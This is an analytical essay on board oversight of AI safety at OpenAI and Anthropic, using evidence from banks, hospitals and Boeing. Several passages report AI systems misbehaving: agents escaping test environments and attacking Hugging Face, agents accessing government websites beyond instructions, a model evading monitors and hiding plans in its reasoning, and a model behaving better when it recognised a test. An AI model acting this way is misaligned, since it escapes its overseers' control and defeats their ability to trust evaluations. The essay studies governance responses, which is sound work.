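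An earlier version of the study, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), counted an independent director as an expert if they worked in a financial institution, had a finance job elsewhere, taught a subject such as finance or economics, or invested professionally. Experts made up only 22% of independent directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008. Large banks with more experts held less capital to absorb losses but didn't lend more against property. Minton and colleagues warn that banks already inclined to take risks may simply attract financial experts. They also note that Fernandes and Fich, who measured expertise by directors' years in banking, got very different results for the same crisis.

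### How expertise can raise or lower risk

The German and American results are compatible if expertise helps directors achieve whatever they are aiming for. Suppose a bank's shareholders have $50 million at stake, and the bank can choose between two investments. Depositors, insurers and taxpayers bear any loss beyond that amount.

| | Investment A | Investment B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, with a 95% chance | $10 million | $2 million |
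| Loss, with a 5% chance | $300 million | $50 million |
| Average result for shareholders | +$7 million | −$0.6 million |
| Average result for everyone | −$5.5 million | −$0.6 million |

An expert board that serves shareholders rejects B and accepts A. A board that doesn't understand either investment may buy both if a salesman calls them safe, or refuse both out of caution. Expertise therefore prevents blunders such as B but encourages gambles such as A. This would explain the German result if inexperienced boards mostly approved blunders, and the American result if expert boards mostly approved gambles.

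Minton and colleagues suggested in 2011 that experts with a duty to shareholders would favour more risk. They also offered another explanation: experts were more willing to accept complex investments because they found them familiar. Familiarity could have the same effect on an AI company's board. A researcher who has helped train thirty models without an accident may find the thirty-first less alarming than an outsider would.

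Evidence from smaller German banks suggests that a duty to shareholders isn't the whole explanation. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, studied 200 regional cooperative banks, which usually belong to their customers. Banks with more financial expertise on their boards took more risk and performed no better. The researchers suspect that entrepreneurs on these boards were overconfident.

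Later research doesn't settle the disagreement. *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (Hau, Radach and Thum, 2024) lists studies from Europe, the US, Asia and Africa, most of which link expertise to better performance. The results on risk are mixed. Most of the studies measure performance by profits, which also rise when a bank takes risks that haven't yet led to losses.

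Requiring expertise by law may do little to increase it. Since 2009, German law has required a bank's supervisory board to have the knowledge and experience to oversee its managers. By 2023, boards' scores in the survey had risen only slightly, and banks with weak boards in 2008 generally still had them. According to Hau and colleagues, the regulator had rejected very few candidates since 2010.

Directors' expertise also has to match the risks their company faces. Hau and colleagues cite Credit Suisse, which made the head of a pharmaceutical company its vice chairman in 2015 and also had Sebastian Thrun, a pioneer of self-driving cars, on its board. The bank ran out of cash in March 2023. We can't conclude from one failure that bankers would have done better, but an AI expert was probably no better at judging a bank's balance sheet than a banker is at judging a test of an AI model.

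An expert director who owns a large stake in an AI company may use that expertise to find the most profitable level of risk. Technical knowledge should improve safety more when the directors who have it own no shares, like the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, or must put the mission first, as OpenAI's directors must on safety issues.

### Why a board may not use what one director knows

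The bank studies measure what directors know, but not whether they share it with one another. A group can choose badly even when its members together have all the facts they need. Psychologists call a situation a hidden profile when the best choice is clear only if members combine facts that they hold separately.

Suppose a board of five is deciding whether to release a model. All five know three reasons for releasing it: it passed the standard tests, early customers are happy, and a rival has released something similar. Each director also knows one reason for delay that nobody else has heard:

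- The testers had only four days.
- The model behaved better when it recognised a test.
- An early customer got past the filter.
- The company hasn't finished a security upgrade.
- A senior safety researcher has just resigned.

If all the reasons are equally strong, each director counts three for release and one against, but together they have three for and five against.

Discussion may not correct this. Suppose each director has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that all five know then has an 83% chance of coming up, because any of them can raise it, but a fact that only one knows has just a 30% chance. The directors will all turn against the release only if they hear at least four of the five reasons for delay, which happens 3% of the time. If the chair asks each director in turn for their worries, and each then has a 90% chance of sharing theirs, the chance of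 hearing at least four reasons rises to 92%.

In a 1985 experiment, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president, one of whom was the best on the full evidence. When every member had all the information, most groups chose the best candidate. When the experimenters divided the information about that candidate's strengths among the members, most groups chose someone else, even though together they still had all the information.

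In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies, from 25 years of research, of hidden profiles, in which information is divided among a group's members. These groups were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all knew everything. They also spent far more of their discussions on facts that everyone already knew. *Quality of group decisions by board members*, which reports an experiment with directors, attributes part of the problem to confirmation bias, because groups tend to stay with the option most members preferred before they talked.

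These experiments probably exaggerate the problem for boards, because the experimenters designed the tasks so that the shared facts would mislead, and because directors can ask for more information, which the students couldn't. But a safety specialist on a board often has the kind of knowledge that groups neglect. Nobody else on the board can confirm it, and the other directors may not see why it matters. The specialist may also forget to mention things that seem obvious.

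In a hidden profile problem, a group can identify the best option only by pooling facts that different members hold. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in 2006 that groups solved these problems more often when their members started out with different preferences, even if nobody had preferred the best option. A board can also ask a director to argue against the favoured option. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with such a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but they also had more personal conflict. The paper recommends the method only for teams that already value critical debate, and notes that it may work less well when the hidden facts are harder to bring out.

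### One expert or several

A board can also err the other way and defer to its expert completely. The earlier release example shows why this is a mistake. In that example, seven ordinary directors had an expected loss of 0.28 when three objections blocked a release. Now suppose that an expert objects to 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, while ordinary directors still object to 70% and 20%.

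| Who decides | Rule for blocking a release | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | The expert objects | 0.60 |
| Two experts | Either objects | 0.23 |
| Two experts who share one opinion in 30% of cases | Either objects | 0.34 |
| Three experts | Two object | 0.17 |
| One expert and six ordinary directors | The expert and one other object, or three others do | 0.19 |

One expert deciding alone does worse than seven ordinary directors because nobody catches the expert's mistakes, and one unsafe model in ten gets through. Adding a second expert cuts the loss by more than half, though by less if the two tend to make the same mistakes. A board with one expert and six other directors who judge for themselves does even better than two experts deciding alone.

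That last result depends on the other six directors judging for themselves. If they copy the expert, the loss goes back up to 0.60. On a highly technical question, the six may also do worse than these figures suggest, in which case the expert's opinion should count for more. A board can reduce copying by asking its expert to explain the evidence at the start of the discussion and give a recommendation only at the end. The other directors then learn what the expert knows before they find out how the expert will vote.

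Directors who hear from only one specialist can't tell a well-supported judgment from a personal hunch. If a second specialist disagrees, the other directors learn that the question is open and can ask what evidence would settle it.

### Kolter and Christiano at OpenAI

OpenAI's safety committee, the SSC, has at least two specialists. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who joined the board in 2024. He studies how to make AI models withstand attack. In 2023 he and his colleagues showed that a program could find strings of text that made chatbots ignore their safety training.

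Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC in September 2026. He works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. He had also been a trustee of Anthropic's LTBT.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explains why he joined. He thinks AI may soon automate AI research completely, perhaps within months and perhaps only after several years. Better systems would then build still better ones, and six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the past decade. Companies also train AI agents to maximize reward, which might teach the agents to seek power, resist human control and hide what they have done. He thinks recent incidents show that this danger is more than theoretical. If such systems became far more capable than people, he expects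 humanity would permanently lose control of them and most people could die.

Christiano puts the risk of such a catastrophe at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years, so he expects the danger to grow. He presents the numbers as a rough statement of his beliefs, not as the output of a model.

Christiano doesn't think that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on course to make the risk acceptable. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly by improving its safeguards, slowing development where necessary and sharing evidence about risk. He says he is neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

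His estimates cover the whole industry, so a director can't treat them as the risk of releasing one model. Much of the danger he describes would arise inside a company, so a committee that considered only releases to customers could miss it.

Colleagues should also read a director's vote differently if they know he is a worrier. Suppose he objects to 95% of unsafe models but also to 40% of safe ones. His objection multiplies the odds that a model is unsafe by only 2.4, while his approval divides them by 12. Colleagues may get used to his objections and stop listening. They should discount each one somewhat, but a model that worries both him and a less anxious director deserves serious concern.

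Kolter and Christiano can check each other on many questions, such as whether a test was thorough enough, but their specialities differ. If Kolter defers to Christiano on whether a model might deceive its developers, and Christiano defers to Kolter on whether attackers could break its safeguards, the committee relies on one expert for each subject. Outside reviewers could provide a second opinion more cheaply than additional directors could.

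### The dispute over Anthropic's trustees

The trustees of Anthropic's LTBT have much broader backgrounds. The table lists the four serving in October 2026, as described by Kahn and in Anthropic's announcements about Fontaine and Bernanke.

| Trustee | Background | Closest kind of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah, chair | Heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Running a large organisation |
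| Richard Fontaine | Heads a security think tank; worked at the National Security Council and the State Department | Risks to national security |
| Ben Bernanke | Chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014; won a Nobel Prize for research on banks and financial crises | Managing a catastrophe |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist; led large astronomy projects; advises the US government on defence and technology | Technical knowledge, but from outside AI research |

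Stubbs has the background closest to AI. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026), he advised Harvard's largest faculty on generative AI, helping to secure access to models such as Claude and to write guidance on using them. That work gives him experience of what AI can do for researchers, but it is different from studying how a model might deceive its developers.

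The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This complaint is not new. When Anthropic first described the trust, it listed AI safety first among the trustees' fields. But Christiano and Jason Matheny, whom *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* calls the trust's two AI safety experts, had left by May 2024, and nobody had yet replaced them.

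Anthropic argues for broad expertise because AI will affect far more than technology. When it announced Fontaine's appointment, it named global health, international security and democratic institutions as areas that AI will reshape. It expects Bernanke to help it understand how AI affects workers and economies. Kahn reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, stressed Stubbs's habit of following evidence even against the prevailing view in his field. That habit would help any board that has to question confident managers.

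The case for breadth is stronger for trustees than for directors. The trustees' main power is to elect directors, so they rarely need to judge a safety test themselves. They do need to recognise people who can, and the directors they have chosen don't include a safety researcher. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists those directors, as of October 2026, as Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Hastings co-founded Netflix, and Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors. Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, so he at least knows an industry that must test its products for harm before selling them.

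Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was the only one of Anthropic's six directors at that time with a career in AI research. If the other directors defer to him on technical questions, they are relying on the person they are supposed to check. The trustees also advise the company on AI's risks, and without a safety specialist among them, they too may have to rely on management's account.

In October 2026 the trust had one vacancy among its own members and one among the directors it elects, so it could have added two safety specialists without removing anyone. Finding suitable people may be harder. Christiano left the trust before taking a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and Matheny left because of a possible conflict of interest. Many people who know enough about AI safety to serve have worked for an AI company, may want to work for one, or hold government posts that deal with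 one. A company that insists on complete independence may therefore have to accept less expertise or pay specialists enough to give up other work.

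## Safety committees and how decisions reach them

A specialist on a board can judge only the cases that reach the board, and many boards leave the review of those cases to a committee. The committee's members see more of the evidence than the other directors, so the others tend to follow their advice. The group that decides on safety in practice may therefore be much smaller than the board.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had four members when OpenAI gave it the power to delay releases in September 2024, as Peters reported in The Verge. In October 2026, Anthropic's safety and risk committee had two members, from a board of six. Delaware's default quorum and voting rules apply to committees too, so a committee of four can act on two votes if one member is absent. A committee of two can act only if both members attend and agree.

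A small committee needs better judges than a full board does. In the earlier release example, seven ordinary directors had an expected loss of 0.28 under the best voting rule. With four such directors, it was at least 0.59, and with two, at least 0.79. With two experts, it was only 0.23. Leaving safety to two people therefore works if they know the subject or prepare far more thoroughly than their colleagues would.

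The loss of 0.79 assumes that either of the committee's two members can block a release. If management can release a model unless both object, the committee lets through about half of all unsafe models, and the loss rises to 2.59. Releasing nothing would result in a loss of 0.95.

### From test results to a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, sets out how the company decides on models that might cause severe harm:

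1. Staff run automated tests on the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. It can first ask for deeper research, such as tests by outside experts.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how it could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing or recommend stronger safeguards.
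4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk.
5. The SSC can review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse it.

Under this process, management supervises the writing of the evidence, chooses the people who assess it and makes a decision before the case reaches the SSC. The chief executive or a designee appoints the advisory group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who settles the group's decisions. In the earlier version that Caputo described, the chief executive consulted the board about these appointments, but the 2025 version does not include this step.

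The advisory group can delay a release by asking for more evidence, but only as long as management lets it, because leadership can decide without the group. This arrangement makes one person answerable for the decision and prevents a committee of employees from stalling a safe model indefinitely. But it also means that nobody below the board can stop a release that the chief executive wants.

A warning can also get lost at each step. Suppose a tester's doubt has an 80% chance of getting into the report, the same chance of getting from there into the group's recommendation, and the same chance of getting from there to the SSC. The committee would hear of it only 51% of the time. If the doubt always got through one of these steps, that would rise to 64%. Adding an outside assessor who has a 50% chance of finding the same problem and telling the committee directly would instead raise it from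 51% to 76%.

### Approving a release or reversing it

OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general give the SSC more power than the framework does. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires a contract between OpenAI's nonprofit and its for-profit company to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can also require further safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

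The right to approve a release gives a board much more power than the right to reverse management's decision, because a release that doesn't need approval goes ahead when directors are busy, divided or badly informed.

Outsiders can't tell which version operates in practice. The contract is not public, and Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not updated the framework since before the restructuring. It's also unclear which decisions go to the committee. OpenAI (2025) described the SSC in February as overseeing "major model releases", which requires someone to decide which releases are major. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model.

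The SSC's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has any staff of its own. Under the California agreement, the company must provide the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably requires, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. A shortage of staff would therefore be partly the nonprofit's own choice. But most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Taylor is unlikely to press for a large oversight staff if he sees the nonprofit that way.

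Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, testified in May 2026 that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority. This could mean that management respects the committee or that the committee has asked for little.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

The hardest known case for this process came that summer. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

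OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps that resembled the conditions of the Hugging Face attack. Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did.

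OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Selected organisations got it first, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The main weakness disclosed in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) was that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. It is less likely to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, and when testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

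Neither *Path to Astra* nor the *Safety overview* identifies who approved the release. The SSC may have approved it in advance or reviewed it afterwards, and both accounts are consistent with either. Kolter testified four months before the release, so his testimony can't settle the question. Six days after the release, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the committee.

The framework had some force, since crossing a threshold led OpenAI to delay a flagship model. The standard for ending the delay was weaker. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. According to Not For Private Gain, it had not done so when it gave Astra that rating. OpenAI therefore chose the safeguards, tested them and judged them sufficient in less than four weeks, without a published standard that predated the model, so a director who wanted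 to object had no agreed standard to cite.

### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28 OpenAI announced that it was delaying its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's researchers had raised security concerns, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI needed to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. A week earlier the company had paused training of its most advanced models after its agents went beyond their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites.

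Who decided to delay the release is not public. Under the framework, Sam Altman or someone he designated would have made the decision, but the SSC also had the power to require a delay. An employee explained the delay, which slightly suggests that management decided it, though OpenAI might have used the same spokesperson for a committee decision.

OpenAI has not disclosed whether management or the SSC decided on the delay, so the delay is evidence that the company can stop a release, but not that its board can. If management decided, the company's researchers can get a risky model stopped without the directors' help. If the SSC did, a small board committee can hold back one of the company's most important products.

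### Decisions that don't look like releases

OpenAI's worst known safety failure of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face, began during evaluations of its models, not with a decision to release anything. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the events before the attack. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7. The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations.

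The SSC has authority over the development of models as well as their release, so it had authority over these decisions. But it is not public whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI later said that the SSC would oversee its investigation of the attack.

Under a rule that sent any suspected escape from a test environment to the SSC within a day, the committee would have received the June warning more than a week before the evaluations resumed. But the rule could also produce dozens of alerts, since one employee said that related incidents had "been happening for a while". Part-time directors can't investigate that many, so the committee would need staff to sort them.

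OpenAI has since added its own checks. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that Astra models must pass before employees can use them, and monitoring that alerts people who can stop a run. These checks work faster than any committee could. The board's job is to make sure that they exist and that someone tells it when they fail.

### Who writes the evidence

In July 2026 OpenAI reorganised the teams that produce much of the evidence. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the safety teams would answer to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Jain became interim head.

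The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI replied that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that the leaders of its work on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that the newspaper did not withdraw its report. Both sides agree that senior staff in separate teams are now responsible for the separate risks, but they disagree about whether those teams still form one preparedness team.

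For the SSC, having someone look at all the risks together matters more than the team's name. Three specialists might each report that a model is acceptable in their own field and miss a danger that combines hacking with self-improvement. Jain could assess the risks together, but she reports to an executive who is also responsible for research. Safety staff who work closely with researchers probably hear about problems sooner, but an executive in charge of both can settle a conflict between research and safety before anyone higher up learns of it.

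### The letter from three dismissed employees

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment. A week later they wrote to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

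Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang deny several accusations, including that they leaked information for a news story about AI designs that are harder to monitor. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, in the Hugging Face investigation, and says he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing. Balesni had been seeking agreement between companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, and says he coordinated this with directors and senior executives. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

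This account comes from only one side, and a company may have good reason to dismiss people who share confidential material. But even a justified dismissal can frighten other employees if they don't know what they're allowed to share. The SSC would have trouble noticing this, since a drop in warnings could mean that there are fewer problems or that employees are more afraid to report them.

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company, to avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor, and to reaffirm that employees may raise concerns, with clear rules for working with outside safety organisations. The third request is the easiest to meet and the most useful to a board, because it protects a source of information other than management.

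The SSC's authority to act on the letter is again unclear, because the committee oversees safety "processes and practices", which might or might not include how the company treats safety staff. At the least, it could interview the three and ask management to notify it before dismissing anyone who works on safety.

OpenAI partly met the first request in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models from inside the company. The pilot would help the SSC most if the assessors could take bad news to the committee without management's permission.

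### Anthropic's committee of two

When Anthropic filed to go public, its safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Reuters' story on KSL names them but does not describe the committee's powers. Both sit on the company's main board, unlike the SSC's chair, who is not allowed to be a director of OpenAI's for-profit company. Narasimhan and Liddell hear everything Anthropic's board hears, but they also share responsibility for the company's financial results.

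Narasimhan runs Novartis full time. If he misses a meeting, the committee has no quorum under the default rules, and an urgent decision would go to the full board or to management. A third member would solve this and also break ties. Anthropic had an empty board seat that it could have used to add one.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since revised, gave directors notice of release decisions but no vote. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to deploy a model that had crossed a danger threshold. They shared the decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) before going ahead. The directors could have intervened under their general authority, but would have had to organise themselves to do so.

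Anthropic put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its board's nominating committee. Nasdaq doesn't require that committee to be independent because it treats Anthropic as a controlled company, since the LTBT elects most of the directors. Nominating committees often recommend who should sit on a board's other committees, so an executive may help choose the people who check management on safety. Guo and Masulis linked this kind of influence to weaker oversight.

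### Risk officers in banks

Banks have long had people whose job is to warn the board about danger. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) scored large US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive whose pay was high relative to the chief executive's, and if its risk committee met often and included a director with banking experience.

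Banks with higher scores before the 2007–2008 crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares fell less on the worst trading days. Higher scores were also linked to smaller extreme losses over the whole period from 1995 to 2010. But cautious banks may both hire powerful risk officers and avoid dangerous loans, so the officers may deserve only part of the credit.

Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the financial crisis than those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. OpenAI's arrangement in 2026 was closer to the second kind, since its head of safety systems was at least two levels below the board.

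A risk officer can also make others less careful. Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin (2017) found that US banks bought more of the new, risky derivatives after appointing a chief risk officer. They suggest that traders policed themselves less once someone else was in charge of risk. The same could happen at an AI company if researchers assume the SSC will catch whatever they miss, while the SSC assumes researchers will report any problems.

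### Hospital boards and the quality of care

Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein (2010) surveyed the board chairs of more than 700 US nonprofit hospitals. Fewer than half put quality of care among their board's top two priorities. Boards paid more attention to quality at hospitals that more often gave the recommended treatment for conditions such as heart attacks and pneumonia.

At hospitals with low scores, 58% of chairs thought their care was better than at a typical hospital, and none thought it was worse. The chairs had access to their hospitals' data, and national figures existed for comparison. An AI company's directors have no such figures, so they are at least as likely to overrate their company's safety.

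Later studies connect boards to outcomes more closely. Joanna Jiang and colleagues (2009) found lower death rates at hospitals whose boards had a quality committee and at hospitals that tied executives' evaluations to quality and safety. Thomas Tsai and colleagues (2015) found that managers at hospitals in the United States and England monitored quality better when boards paid more attention to it, and that better-managed hospitals gave better care. This plausibly explains how a board that meets a few times a year could affect patients.

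None of these studies shows that creating a committee saves lives, since well-run hospitals may be more likely to have one. But the practices they support are cheap, and an AI company could copy most of them. The SSC could ask for the same few measures every month, such as the number of escapes from test environments, the time staff took to notice each one and the share of evaluations that ran without monitoring. The last figure would have revealed a gap in monitoring before the Hugging Face attack.

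### Boeing and the duty of oversight

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight software had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety, and in September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let the main claim go ahead.

The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the board did not discuss it regularly. According to the complaint, managers reported on safety only when they chose to, mostly to reassure the board, and warnings from inside the company reached management but not the board. The complaint also said the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. Insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

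The court applied a duty established in *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware case. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to the board, or if they have such a system and knowingly ignore its warnings. *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the ice cream case, concerned the first kind of breach. The plaintiff alleged that Blue Bell's managers had received alarming reports about food safety while the board heard only favourable ones. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the court held that officers also have a duty of oversight, which includes passing serious warnings upwards.

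An AI company whose safety committee meets and receives reports would probably satisfy the first part of this duty, even if the reports are weak. The second part may matter more after 2026, because directors who know that their models have broken out of a test environment will find it harder to explain why they ignored the next warning.

Delaware courts have mostly applied the duty to breaches of the law and been reluctant to hold directors liable for taking business risks. AI safety used to look more like a business risk. But Not For Private Gain points out that a California law now exposes OpenAI to penalties if it breaks its own published governance framework. Some safety failures would therefore also break the law. Any damages would still go to the company, not to the people it harmed.

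Boeing's experience shows that adding a safety committee does not necessarily fix a company's safety culture. The company created a board committee on aerospace safety in 2019, which gave warnings a route to the board. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight, and a month later experts reviewing Boeing for the US aviation regulator reported a disconnect between senior management and other employees on safety culture.

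### Ethics boards and internal auditors

Some proposals would put safety questions to people outside the board of directors. In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier list the choices a company faces in setting up an ethics board: its responsibilities, legal form, members and resources, and whether its decisions bind the company.

Whether a committee's decisions are binding or advisory has mattered most in practice. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an outside ethics board, and in 2022 a majority of its members voted against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. Axon announced the drones anyway. Nine members resigned, and the company put the project on hold. An advisory board can therefore have some influence by threatening to resign publicly, but it can use that threat only once. Google dissolved its outside council on AI in 2019, about a week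 after announcing it, because of protests over its members.

Binding power would make an ethics board more useful but also more dangerous, since its errors would bind the company too. The SSC already has binding power formally. It lacks independent information more than authority, so a second body that read the same reports would add little.

Schuett addresses that problem directly in a separate paper, where he argues that companies building the most advanced AI need an internal audit function. This team would check whether the company's risk management works and report to the board instead of to management. It could also receive complaints from employees. Schuett acknowledges that its value would depend on finding capable auditors. Few people can audit the safety testing of a frontier model, and the company's own safety teams want to hire them too.

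### What the EU's code asks of boards

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security divides responsibility for severe risks into four roles. The table compares the chapter's preferred arrangements for large companies with their closest equivalents at OpenAI.

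| Role | Who should hold it | Closest match at OpenAI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overseeing risk management | A committee of the board, or another independent body | The SSC; for EU purposes, the board of OpenAI Ireland |
| Owning the risks | Executives who run research and products | The chief executive or a designee |
| Supporting and monitoring the risk owners | An executive who does not run research or products | The head of safety systems, under a vice president of research and safety |
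| Checking that the system works | Internal auditors or an equivalent, with outside checks where appropriate | The embedded outside assessors |

A company that follows this pattern can presume it meets the code's requirement, but it may also do so in other ways. The code also asks companies to give these people enough resources and not to retaliate against employees who report risks to the authorities.

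OpenAI gives the first role to the directors of its Irish subsidiary, who oversee severe risks for EU purposes under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. The SSC sees only important changes to that framework. A parent company can normally remove its subsidiary's directors, so they are in a weak position to stop a release that the parent wants. Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) replies in effect that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and goes beyond what the law requires.

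OpenAI's structure conflicts most clearly with the code on the third role. Under the code, the executive who monitors risk should have no responsibility for research, because someone whose success depends on a new model has a reason to find it safe. OpenAI's July reorganisation gave both jobs to one vice president. The company could still match the code's division of roles by giving the monitoring role to another senior executive. If that executive also reported directly to the SSC, the committee would regularly receive evidence from outside the research organisation.

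## How a faction can control a board

A faction of directors who have already agreed how to vote can defeat a safety committee, even one with good evidence. The faction doesn't have to persuade the whole board, and under some rules it can win with fewer than half the seats.

### Control with fewer than half the votes

On a board of seven, four directors who always vote together decide every vote, and three can win almost as often. If the other four vote independently and are each as likely to vote yes as no, a faction of three wins whenever at least one of them agrees with it, which happens 94% of the time. The same faction would win 89% of votes on a board of nine and 81% on a board of fifteen.

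A small group within a faction can also control how the whole faction votes. If four of seven directors promise to vote however most of them prefer, any three of the four can decide for the whole board. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a narrow majority of general shareholder votes, and a majority of the founders normally decides how to cast those votes, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Four founders could therefore control all those votes, even if the other three disagreed.

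Absences help a faction too. If only four of seven directors attend a meeting, three votes are enough.

### The Banzhaf index

In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf showed that the number of votes a member holds can be a poor measure of the member's power. His example was a county board in New York State whose six members cast 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes. A motion needed 16 of the 30 votes to pass. Any two of the three largest members could pass a motion, and no motion could pass without two of them, so the five votes held by the three smallest members could never change a result.

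Banzhaf's measure counts how often each member's vote is decisive. List every way the other members could vote. In some of these cases the motion passes if the member votes yes and fails if the member votes no. Let *s* be the number of such cases for a member. The member's Banzhaf index is

*s* / (the sum of *s* over all members).

On a board of seven directors with equal votes, a director decides the outcome when exactly three of the other six vote yes. That happens in 20 of the 64 ways those six can vote. This is true for every director, so each has one seventh of the voting power.

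The index describes a board's voting rules but not its directors. It treats every pattern of votes as equally likely, whereas most real board votes are unanimous. It also ignores persuasion, so a respected director may have far more influence than the index shows. But it is useful for working out who gains when the rules change or a seat is empty.

### Anthropic's seven seats

According to loops, three groups elected Anthropic's directors in October 2026, before the company listed its shares.

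| Who elects the directors | Seats | Directors on October 7, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan; one seat vacant |
| Common shareholders | 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
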